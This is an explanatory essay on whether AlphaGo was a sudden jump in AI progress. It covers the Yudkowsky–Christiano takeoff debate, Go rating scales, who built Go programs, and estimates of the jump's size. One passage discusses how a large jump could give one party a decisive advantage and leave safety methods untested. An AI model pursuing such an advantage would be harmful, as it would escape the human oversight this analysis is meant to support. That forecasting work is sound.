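# AlphaGo and sudden jumps in AI progress: what happens when large laboratories replace individual programmers

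## What was claimed about AlphaGo, and what do the terms mean?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games of a match against Fan Hui, the European champion. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, noted that people had expected this to take at least another decade. AlphaGo has been a standard example in arguments about AI forecasting ever since. Some people take it as proof that AI can leap far ahead of its past progress with little notice. Others attribute the win to a wealthy company taking up a problem that hardly anyone had spent money on.

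Both readings appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online chat on 14 September that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky had written objections to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, whose central forecast is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On that view, somewhat weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal before very powerful AI arrives. AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's counterexamples. He wrote that it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

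Christiano thought this made too much of AlphaGo. He answered that to "pull an AlphaGo" is what happens when a field moves from "SOTA being set by an individual programmer to a large lab". SOTA, or state of the art, is the best performance any system has reached on a task by a given date. He added that even then the jump was "more like a few years".

Yudkowsky replied with the example of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which he took to be a significant advance on GPUs, the graphics chips that most developers buy. He argued that if some specialised use of advanced AI turned out to be especially important, then "you can have everything behave smoothly and still get a jump that way". Christiano rejected the example, saying that TPUs were about the same as GPUs and probably a bit worse, and Yudkowsky did not feel expert enough to contradict him. But the general point, that one narrow part of an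 industry can jump while the industry's overall figures rise steadily, does not depend on the chips.

### The argument in four premises

Christiano never set his argument out as a list. Yudkowsky put much of it together first, as a guess at what Christiano would say, and Christiano then confirmed and amended it. It comes to this:

1. AlphaGo was a jump of a few years ahead of the trend, and no more.
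2. A rise in effort caused the jump. Effort here means the people, money and computing power that go into improving performance at a task.
3. A crowded field, in which many well-funded groups already compete to improve the same measure, offers no gains as easy as the ones DeepMind found in Go.
4. Powerful AI will come out of a crowded field.

If all four hold, nobody should expect a developer to pull an AlphaGo with powerful AI.

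The size of the jump is a matter of measurement, and Christiano acknowledged that he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games. Within a week he had raised his estimate to about ten years, which he agreed was a lot bigger than five. The claim about effort matters more to the argument. When Christiano resumed the discussion on 20 September with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, he explained the rapid progress in Go by saying that "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". If the progress came mostly from a new idea instead, heavy investment in a field would be much weaker protection against the next jump, since new ideas can appear in well-funded fields too.

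The premise about crowded fields is a generalisation that can be tested against evidence from other technologies. Christiano expected individual AI projects to make sudden gains all the time, for instance when somebody tells the team about a training trick it had missed. He did not expect this of the projects that hold the record, because they have already "picked the low hanging fruit". Over the two chats, he and Yudkowsky came to describe their difference as one between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano thinks that innovations start small and turn into industries as they grow, so many people are already improving a technology in small steps by the time it matters a lot. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first aeroplane that flew, which had no predecessor that flew 80% as well.

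In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research. He expected that a future developer of powerful AI would be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D". If total spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, he said, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view. This follows from his account of Go, because such a leap would repeat what DeepMind did there. He also granted that someone could still pull ahead in an industry with hundreds of billions behind it, though with difficulty. So even if every premise of his argument is true, jumps at the frontier are unlikely but still possible.

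### How players and programs measure strength in Go

Christiano proposed measuring progress in Go by how fast Elo ratings rise with time or with spending. Elo is one of two scales of strength in Go, and people in this debate switch between them.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. For chess, Silver and colleagues give figures of 35 legal moves and 80 moves per game. No program can search every line of play in either game, and Go has far more of them than chess.

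Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Each rank of difference between amateurs corresponds to a handicap of about one stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, with a difference of only two or three stones between 1 dan and 9 dan.

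Handicap games can be used to place a weak program on the human scale. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a chart on computer-go.info, uses them to rate programs from public games against people. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, classed as 6-dan amateurs in the chart, each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the world's leading program. One won and two lost, which puts Handtalk at around 6 kyu. The chart depends on the assumption that one stone represents the same difference in strength at every level of play, and nobody can be sure of that.

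Elo ratings came from chess and need only the results of games. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the share of games the stronger player should win is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player is expected to win 50% of games against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a lead of 100 points, about 76% with a lead of 200, and 91% with a lead of 400. Only differences in rating are meaningful, and only among players linked by their games. The European Go Federation spaces its amateur ranks 100 points apart, whereas on the scale that Silver and colleagues used, one amateur rank is worth roughly 230 points, or 79% of wins. Elo ratings from different lists therefore cannot be compared directly.

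AlphaGo's results show that the two scales agree only roughly. In DeepMind's own tournament, the single-machine version of AlphaGo had a rating of 2890, and Crazy Stone, the strongest rival, had 1929. Under the formula, that 961-point lead corresponds to winning 99.6% of games. At 230 points a rank, it is a little over four ranks. But when DeepMind gave three of the rival programs a four-stone handicap, which equals three free moves under that tournament's rules, their ratings rose by 458 to 597 points. A free move was thus worth about 150 to 200 points to these programs, somewhat less than a rank.

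Yudkowsky distrusted stones for a different reason. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like on a graph of pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. The general worry is reasonable, since with enough freedom to choose the measure one can flatten almost any curve. But Christiano and colleagues settled at least part of it. Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo played anyone, and he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points. Converting at a fixed rate only relabels the axis, so it doesn't change the shape of the graph or the number of years by which a new record beats the trend.

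### How to measure a jump in years

Elo points cannot tell us whether AlphaGo was a bigger surprise than, say, a record-breaking ship. Years can, at least roughly. The usual method comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a small research group wrote for a survey of past technologies. It starts from a trend, the line or curve that fits past records and that one can extend to later dates. A jump, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, is a single advance well above the trend:

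jump in years = (new record − last record) / (past progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new system now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed since the last record, so the jump is 95 years.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the old rate of progress. A gain of 1,000 Elo points in two years is a two-year jump if the record had been rising by 250 points a year, but an eight-year jump if it had been rising by 100. People can therefore agree on AlphaGo's results and disagree about the size of its jump because they fit different trends to earlier programs. AI Impacts leaves the choice of period and curve to the researcher's judgment, with a preference for straight lines and exponentials. The researcher also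 judges whether the new record departs clearly from a well-established trend, and if it does, the group calls the jump robust. When earlier data are sparse or noisy, even a record far above the fitted line can be unsurprising.

Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, the jump is zero if a record stands still for a century and someone then makes up all the expected progress at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes the first step from nothing to something, because every new kind of object has such a step and the formula would give it an infinite size.

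AI Impacts' lists are hard to apply to AlphaGo because they include only jumps of ten years or more, and call them large from a hundred. Ten years is a modest threshold for bridges or cathedrals but a very high one for AI. A jump of "a few years" would not appear on the lists, and neither does the 2007 chess record, which AI Impacts puts at a bit over five years ahead of the previous trend. If the lists are cited to show that jumps are rare, they are evidence about bigger jumps than the one Christiano first described, though his later estimate of about ten years would be right at the threshold.

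### A jump or a change of slope

A record can also get ahead of its old trend because progress has become permanently faster. This is a change of slope, which is easy to mistake for a jump when the observations are far apart. Suppose the top rating in a game rises by 100 Elo points a year until 2012 and by 300 a year from then on. Someone who looks only at 2012 and 2016 sees a gain of 1,200 points, or twelve years of progress at the old rate in four years, and reports a jump of eight years, even though the rating rose steadily throughout that period.

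A jump in progress often comes with a faster rate of growth afterwards. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the trend in airspeed records by 19 years in 1956, and that average growth in the record then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. In superconductors, a material from 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly rise in the highest working temperature went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. AI Impacts counts one surprising record as a jump, and starts a new, steeper trend only after two in a row.

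Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo is consistent with two patterns. A large laboratory might make the easy gains once and then advance at the old pace, or it might keep spending and keep improving faster than lone programmers ever did. The two patterns imply quite different forecasts for later years, and a single record in 2015 or 2016 isn't enough to tell which is right.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

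So far, "sudden" has meant that the record moved ahead of its past trend. People also use the word when one developer is far ahead of the others, or when a technology affects the world with little warning. They often use AlphaGo as an example of all three at once, which causes a lot of confusion.

AlphaGo's 494 wins in 495 games against other programs are evidence of a capability gap, the difference in performance between the leading developer and the next at one date. The wins alone do not show how many years ahead of trend AlphaGo was. A gap can open without any jump in progress if the leader keeps to the trend while its rivals fall behind. A new method that every developer adopts at the same time can also raise the best performance sharply without putting anyone ahead. Even a huge gap may not last, so what matters to a competitor is the lead time, which is how long the next developer needs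 to reach the leader's present level.

An AI's effects on the world are even less closely tied to its measured progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the growth rate is the same. Alexander later compared this kind of progress on Astral Codex Ten to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a bad place to ski. AlphaGo is closer to the opposite case, a dramatic result in its own field that had little effect on the economy. Much of the 2021 disagreement comes from this difference between progress and effects. Christiano mostly argued about the measured performance and usefulness of AI systems, while Yudkowsky cared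 about the final effect and held that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways".

The senses are connected, which is why people concerned with AI safety study AlphaGo's history. AI Impacts suggests that one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only after a large jump in some measure. Without a jump, people get a warning. They can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and bring in governments, although Astral Codex Ten points out that so many companies and states would then be involved that no one could easily steer the outcome. With a jump, powerful AI may arrive while the conventional view is still that it is thirty years away, and safety methods have to work without any trial and error on systems of that kind. Christiano, who argues for gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

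## Who wrote the strongest Go programs before and after DeepMind?

Christiano's account of AlphaGo depends on the historical claim that an individual programmer held the record in Go before DeepMind took it. This is close to true for the years just before AlphaGo. Crazy Stone and Zen, the two strongest rivals in DeepMind's 2015 tournament, were each written by one or two people. In earlier years, university groups had also produced some of the strongest programs, and the individual programmers relied on other people's ideas, money and machines more than Christiano's phrase suggests.

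Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, sorted fourteen Go programs by who had developed them. Nine came from individuals or pairs, including Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and The Many Faces of Go. The other five, including MoGo and Fuego, came from university groups, and none came from a company laboratory. Grace also noted that we learn little about the effort behind a chess program from knowing that it belongs to one person, because outsiders can't tell how much time the owner spends on it or how many of its ideas come from the wider community. The same is true of Go programs.

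### Lone programmers, academics and borrowed computers

Chen Zhixing wrote Handtalk, and David Fotland wrote The Many Faces of Go. Fotland was an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, where he used his Go program to test the company's new processor. Both men were strong players who built their own knowledge of the game into their programs. This approach worked for years, but progress had stalled by 2004.

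Rémi Coulom, a researcher at the University of Lille, ended the stall. He told the German software company codecentric (2014) in an interview that he was the only programmer of Crazy Stone, but the project grew out of joint work. In 2005 he and Bruno Bouzy were supervising a student, Guillaume Chaslot, who was studying how to judge Go positions by playing out random games. Chaslot left to start a doctorate in Maastricht, and Coulom carried on alone. He combined the random games with a search that spends more time on promising moves, and called the result Monte Carlo tree search. Crazy Stone won its first tournament in January 2006, Coulom published the method, and other programmers soon adopted it.

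Coulom's university also gave him a lot of free time and access to Grid'5000, a French research computer network. In 2010, according to CppCast's *Remi Coulom*, the Japanese publisher Unbalance offered to buy a licence for his code. There was little money in this, because Unbalance had about a third of a world market for Go software worth around a million dollars. Before the offer, Coulom had stopped working on Go for nearly two years because he felt that nobody recognised his work. The field was so small that one academic's discouragement could halt development of a leading program for that long.

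MoGo, Crazy Stone's main rival from 2006 to 2008, was a university project from the start. Its French developers worked with public research institutes and could borrow very large computers. In August 2008, the MoGo Team told a mailing list that their program had just played on 800 cores of Huygens, the Dutch national supercomputer. They described adapting it at short notice as hard and stressful. In that match, MoGo beat Kim MyungWan, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. ScienceBlog's *French software and Dutch national Supercomputer Huygens establish a new world record* (2009) reports that MoGo beat the 9-dan professional Jun-Xun Zhou with a seven-stone handicap in February 2009.

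Fuego had an even longer academic history, which Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues, in *Fuego*, trace back to a games workbench from the mid-1980s and a Go program from 1988. The four authors came from the University of Alberta and IBM, so at least one large company was already involved, if only slightly. Enzenberger began the new program in 2007 because of the success of Crazy Stone and MoGo, and the group released its code in 2008. They wrote that computer Go had made more progress in the previous four years than in the two decades before that.

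Pachi shows how hard it can be to separate an individual's program from a university's. Its main author, Petr Baudiš, was also a student at Charles University in Prague. In his master's thesis, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), Baudiš thanked Jean-loup Gailly for help with every part of Pachi's development. In 1998, Gailly, then a 5-kyu amateur, gave Handtalk twenty stones and won, after playing it many times to find its weaknesses, according to computer-go.info. The Pachi website asked for donations so that Baudiš could spend more time on the program and less on paid work for other people. Yet Pachi occasionally ran on 64 machines with 20 cores each, and in one such game it beat Zhou with the same seven-stone handicap as MoGo.

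Zen, a commercial program whose programmers included Hideki Kato, traded the lead with Crazy Stone in the last years before AlphaGo. Crazy Stone beat Zen in the 2013 final of the UEC Cup, the main annual tournament in Tokyo, and Zen won the rematch a year later. Among AlphaGo's rivals in DeepMind's tournament, Pachi was a distant third behind Zen and Crazy Stone, and Fuego was fourth.

Christiano's "individual programmer" accurately describes the record holders that DeepMind overtook, but it fits the previous ten years poorly, when the record moved between individuals and small academic groups who read one another's papers and, in some cases, one another's code. Throughout, the total effort was tiny by the standards of a large company. Nobody in the field had a full-time team of a dozen people, and Coulom left his university to work full time on game software only in 2014, about when DeepMind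 began its project.

### Facebook sends two people, DeepMind twenty

By then researchers had begun to train deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on the moves of strong human Go players. Two teams tried this independently in 2014, according to *Deep Learning*, a page on ChessProgramming.org. One team was Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey. The other was Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, all of whom later co-authored the AlphaGo paper.

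Facebook followed with darkforest. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did most of the work, starting in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), Tian and Zhu thank one colleague for building distributed systems and another for engineering help, so they had some support from the company. They trained their network on four GPUs in a single machine for about two weeks. A version that added Monte Carlo tree search reached a stable 5-dan rank on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other. Tian and Zhu considered this version as strong as the best programs other than AlphaGo.

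In January 2016 darkforest came third in a KGS tournament, behind Zen and a program called DolBaram. It lost a winning position against Zen because of a bug in how it handled the clock, and Tian and Zhu say it would otherwise have come first. In about eight months, two researchers at one of the richest companies in the world had therefore caught up with the lone programmers but not surpassed them. This result qualifies Christiano's wording, because it suggests that a big company's involvement was not enough to produce an AlphaGo. DeepMind also had a large team, which Facebook's Go project lacked.

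*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) estimates that the AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook. The lower number comes from a remark by David Silver, and the upper one from the AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues, which lists twenty authors. Neither is a count of full-time staff. Eight authors worked on the search and twelve on the neural networks, with several people in both groups, and others managed or advised. Brundage knew of no earlier Go program with a team close to this size and found the effort more comparable to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue or its quiz-show system Watson.

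The team also included people who had already worked on computer Go. Aja Huang was the main author of the Go program Erica, which he had written under Coulom's supervision, according to the ChessProgramming.org page *Rémi Coulom*. Silver had written his doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, where Fuego was developed, and had published on computer Go with one of Fuego's authors. DeepMind hired some of the field's specialists, gave them colleagues who knew neural networks, and paid for the computers.

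### How unusual were AlphaGo's machines?

Brundage searched briefly for the hardware used by other Go programs in early 2016 and found none with more than about 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. AlphaGo's largest tested version had 1,920 CPUs, about fifty times as many, and 280 GPUs. Some older programs, which the search did not cover, had run on far bigger machines than those Brundage found, so the fiftyfold difference overstates the leap.

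| Program | Occasion | Machine used to choose moves |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Computer Olympiad, 2006 | 4 cores |
| MoGo | Match against Kim MyungWan, 2008 | 800 cores |
| Fuego | KGS tournament, 2011 | 12 cores |
| Pachi | Its largest cluster | 1,280 cores |
| Crazy Stone | Planned for a match in October 2014 | 20 cores |
| darkforest | KGS tournament, January 2016 | 64 GPUs |
| AlphaGo | Match against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
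| AlphaGo | Largest tested version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs |

In a 2006 interview that the blog Isegoria quotes, Coulom counted each core as a CPU, calling a computer with two dual-core chips a four-CPU machine. DeepMind probably did the same, since it lists 48 CPUs for a single machine. If so, the cluster that Pachi's documentation describes had slightly more cores than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

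This weakens the claim that AlphaGo's CPUs were unprecedented, but not the wider claim that it used more computing power than any earlier Go program. The old clusters had no GPUs, which run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors, and AlphaGo used 176 of them against Fan Hui. Big machines were also exceptional for the earlier programs, because programmers could sometimes borrow a supercomputer for a match but could not develop on one every day. In the *Sixty-seventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*, Pachi began with only one core on each of its 64 machines, MoGo ran on an ordinary desktop processor, and The Many Faces of Go had twelve cores provided by Microsoft. The hardware list for the *Seventy-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011) shows Fuego on twelve cores and Aya, another program by an individual, on six.

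DeepMind also used about 25 times as much computing as Facebook to train its program, not counting the computing used to generate the self-play games from which AlphaGo learned to judge positions. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days: three weeks on human games, a day of games against itself, and a week on judging positions. That is around 1,450 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day. Tian and Zhu at Facebook trained a darkforest network on four GPUs for two weeks, or 56 GPU-days. The comparison is rough because the GPUs may not have been the same model.

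### Who caught up, and at what cost?

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after the Fan Hui match. The program beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, 4–1 in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor that could also learn other games. It won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

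Companies in Japan and China were the first to make a serious attempt to catch up with DeepMind. In 2016, Zen's programmers worked with the Japanese firm Dwango to build DeepZenGo, which added deep neural networks to Zen. That November it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a former champion. In March 2017 Fine Art, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, beat DeepZenGo in the final of the UEC Cup. Tencent also built a second program, PhoenixGo, based on the design of AlphaGo Zero, and released its code and a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

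Facebook also tried again in 2018 with ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaGo Zero that anyone could download. Tian was again the lead author, now with six colleagues. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) records that the program trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players. Three years before ELF OpenGo, Tian and Zhu had used four GPUs for about the same length of time.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written an earlier Go program called Leela, put the code for Leela Zero online and asked volunteers to donate time on their own GPUs. The project ran for years, and bugs slowed roughly the first tenth of its training. Leela Zero learned partly from games played by ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of DeepMind's program. ELF OpenGo was stronger than Leela Zero at first, but Leela Zero's later networks became much stronger than ELF OpenGo.

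Then an individual programmer returned to the front. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, is the sole author of the paper that introduced KataGo. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the training costs of his program and its predecessors:

| Program | Training hardware | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 41 TPU-years |
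| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, main run | about 27 GPUs for 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo used about a fiftieth as much GPU time as ELF OpenGo, and their totals are directly comparable because both used Nvidia V100s. Wu also estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, though he had to guess some of Leela Zero's computing requirements. AlphaZero's total is for Google's TPUs, which are different chips, so dividing it by a GPU total would not give a meaningful ratio.

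KataGo was a little stronger than ELF OpenGo at the end of this run. It won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches with different search limits, which implies a lead of about 70 to 100 Elo points. KataGo reached this level with surprisingly little computation. To find out why, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one improvement each time.

One of the most useful changes gave the network more to learn from in each game. AlphaZero learned to judge positions only from who won, which didn't show where on the board a game had been lost. Wu trained KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board as well, so a mistake in one corner showed up in the result for that corner. Without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu also had the program search deeply on only a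 quarter of the moves and play the rest quickly. It could then finish more games with the same computing, which reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of about 1.4. Training the network to predict the opponent's reply, an idea Wu took from darkforest, reduced it by a factor of 1.3.

Multiplying the speed-ups from the six changes Wu tested gives a factor of about nine. He thinks this is an underestimate, because several of the changes helped more as training went on, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to better engineering. Because some of the gains depended on knowledge of Go, KataGo is a poor guide to how much computing power it would take to copy a more general system. But it does show that a lone programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs could surpass a program that had needed 2,000 the year before.

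### How long did DeepMind's lead last?

The length of DeepMind's lead depends on which version of AlphaGo one starts from. For the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, the lead was probably between a year and a year and a half. Thirteen months after that match, DeepZenGo won one of its three games against Cho Chikun. That is weak evidence, but by the spring of 2017 Fine Art had beaten leading professionals online and won the UEC Cup. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo by then, so these programs had reached the 2015 version's level without becoming the strongest.

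The estimate is looser for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero because DeepMind never released either program for outsiders to play. ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength within about seven months of AlphaGo Zero's publication, and Leela Zero and KataGo were both stronger than ELF OpenGo by 2019. If either had passed AlphaZero by then, DeepMind had the strongest program for three to four years. It certainly had the strongest program from October 2015 to December 2017, a little over two years. It was no longer competing at Go after that, so we don't know how long it could have stayed ahead.

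Nearly all the developers who tried to catch up with DeepMind also used its papers. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, PhoenixGo and KataGo follow the published design of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. A company that kept its methods secret might have kept its lead much longer, so how fast others caught up in Go is weak evidence about how fast rivals would catch a developer that publishes nothing.

KataGo became the standard program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to exploit the weaknesses of Go programs, targeted KataGo because it was the strongest one available to the public. By then, KataGo's newest networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much as Wu's original run but little more than half as much as Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Volunteers were now donating computing power, as they had for Leela Zero.

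Nobody can name the strongest Go program of 2026 with much confidence. KataGo is probably the strongest program that anyone can download, a narrower title than the one Crazy Stone and Zen used to compete for in Tokyo. Private programs such as Fine Art do not regularly play KataGo on equal hardware, and AlphaZero has never played in public.

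## How many years ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

On reasonable assumptions, AlphaGo was three to twenty years ahead of the trend in computer Go. The range is wide partly because nobody kept good records of how strong Go programs were before 2009, and partly because AlphaGo was several programs. The last of them, AlphaGo Zero, came two years after the match against Fan Hui and was rated about 2,000 Elo points above the version that won it.

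### One stone a year, more or less

In 2013, Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The evidence for most of that period is weak, because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. David Fotland warned that figures from before programs joined the KGS server are poor. Grace's chart of the early years relies on informed guesses by Fotland and by contributors to Sensei's Library, a Go wiki.

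The Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000, gives somewhat firmer evidence. Each year's winner played against trainee professionals in their early teens, with bigger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. The handicap that the best programs needed fell by a bit under one stone a year, but unevenly. It fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change during a separate three-year period. Some of this unevenness is artificial, because the challenge measured progress only in steps of two stones.

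The data improved a lot once the leading programs had ranks on KGS. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the ranks of Zen19, a version of Zen: 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012, a gain of four ranks in about three years. The rate over a longer period is slower. If Handtalk was around 6 kyu at the end of 1997, as handicap games suggest, the record rose ten ranks in the fourteen years to Zen's 5 dan, or about 0.7 a year.

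One stone a year is an average over periods with very different rates of progress. Programs had stalled by 2004, improved quickly after Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, and then slowed again. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, twice in 2012, with handicaps of five stones and then four. A year later, the best programs still needed four stones. In 2014, one of them lost an even match to a 6-dan amateur. Silver and colleagues give AlphaGo's rivals in 2015 KGS ranks of at most 6 dan, only one dan above Zen's rank in 2012.

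People in the field noticed the slowdown. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Kishimoto and Müller, who helped write Fuego, said that programs had improved "dramatically and rapidly" after about 2005 but more slowly in the past few years. They still expected programs to match the best human players eventually, but didn't say when.

Even for the KGS years, the data are rough. Ranks are whole numbers, so a rise of one rank in three years could reflect anything from almost no progress to nearly two ranks. The hardware also varied enormously. According to computer-go.info, one event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops, less than a year before AlphaGo played on more than a thousand CPUs.

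### What did people expect?

Forecasts of superhuman Go depended heavily on whether people made them before or after the slowdown. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counts this forecast as one year off. Grace's later work dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make it two years off.

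Yamashita's answer is easy to reproduce by counting handicap stones. On computer-go.info's scale, the top professionals are equivalent to 9-dan amateurs, so a 5-dan program is four stones weaker and would catch up in four years at one stone a year. Brundage points out that anyone who repeated the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date, since the best KGS ranks had hardly improved.

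Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, made the best-known pessimistic forecast. He told *Wired* in 2014 that a program might need ten years to win without a handicap, but added that he did not like making predictions. Others disagreed at the time. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Alex Champandard recalled a meeting of game AI experts, about a year before AlphaGo, who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress.

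DeepMind's statement that a win had seemed at least a decade away has weak support. Silver and colleagues cite three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been correct, and the 2014 work is the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess. Google Research's *AlphaGo*, the company's announcement, attributed the forecast only to "experts". Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and experts' surprise is only indirect evidence of how far a program is above the trend. Some readers still took the forecast as a measurement and concluded that AlphaGo had beaten the trend by ten years.

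### Christiano's two calculations

On 21 September 2021, Christiano tried twice to work out the size of the jump properly, about two and a half hours apart, and got quite different answers. The transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky includes both.

He first counted in stones:

1. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 to 5 dan by 2012.
2. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger, about four years later. One of those stones came from using more hardware during the game.
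3. AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, was about eight stones stronger again.
4. DeepMind was therefore seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and computing power explained about three of them.
5. That left about six years, or five after some allowance for generous ratings.

The first AlphaGo was hardly ahead of the trend by the second step alone, since the old rate predicts a gain of four or five stones in four years. Christiano accepted that this made the jump look too small. AlphaGo was a prototype and still improving very fast, so he thought it fairer to consider how strong DeepMind's program eventually became.

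Later that day he switched to Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above what he called "the 2012 system", and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of the trend

He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences between very strong programs. That left seven to nine years, but he said his best guess, all things considered, was "probably 10 years". He didn't explain why this was above his range, though he did say he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level. A week earlier he had called the jump "more like a few years".

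Both calculations used DeepMind's ratings and the same five years, but they disagree for three reasons. First, Christiano put AlphaGo Zero's total gain at twelve or thirteen stones, whereas the exact difference in DeepMind's ratings, 3,256 points, is about fourteen stones at 230 points each. This adds nearly two years to the Elo estimate. Second, the Elo calculation assumes slightly slower progress before AlphaGo, 200 points a year instead of the 230 implied by one stone a year, which adds another two years. Third, it allows two years for computing power instead of three.

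The Elo calculation understates the jump because it dates Crazy Stone, the program about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero, to 2012. Silver and colleagues list the version they tested as the 2015 one, so AlphaGo Zero came two years later instead of five. With the right date, the result before deductions is 14 years ahead instead of 11. If 2012 is kept as the starting point, Crazy Stone's rating is too high for that year. If the best program of 2012 was one rank weaker, as the KGS ranks suggest, the answer is about 12 years.

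### Was the stone the wrong unit?

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the first calculation. He worried in general about units chosen in hindsight, and he asked whether professional ranks are close together in Elo or only in handicap stones. He felt that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and that counting it in stones hid this. He was also amazed by the eight-stone gap between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. He wrote that he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win.

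Part of this was a misunderstanding, since Christiano was using "stone" to mean a block of Elo points. But Yudkowsky's question about professional ranks was a good one, and the answer changes the estimate of how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was by several years.

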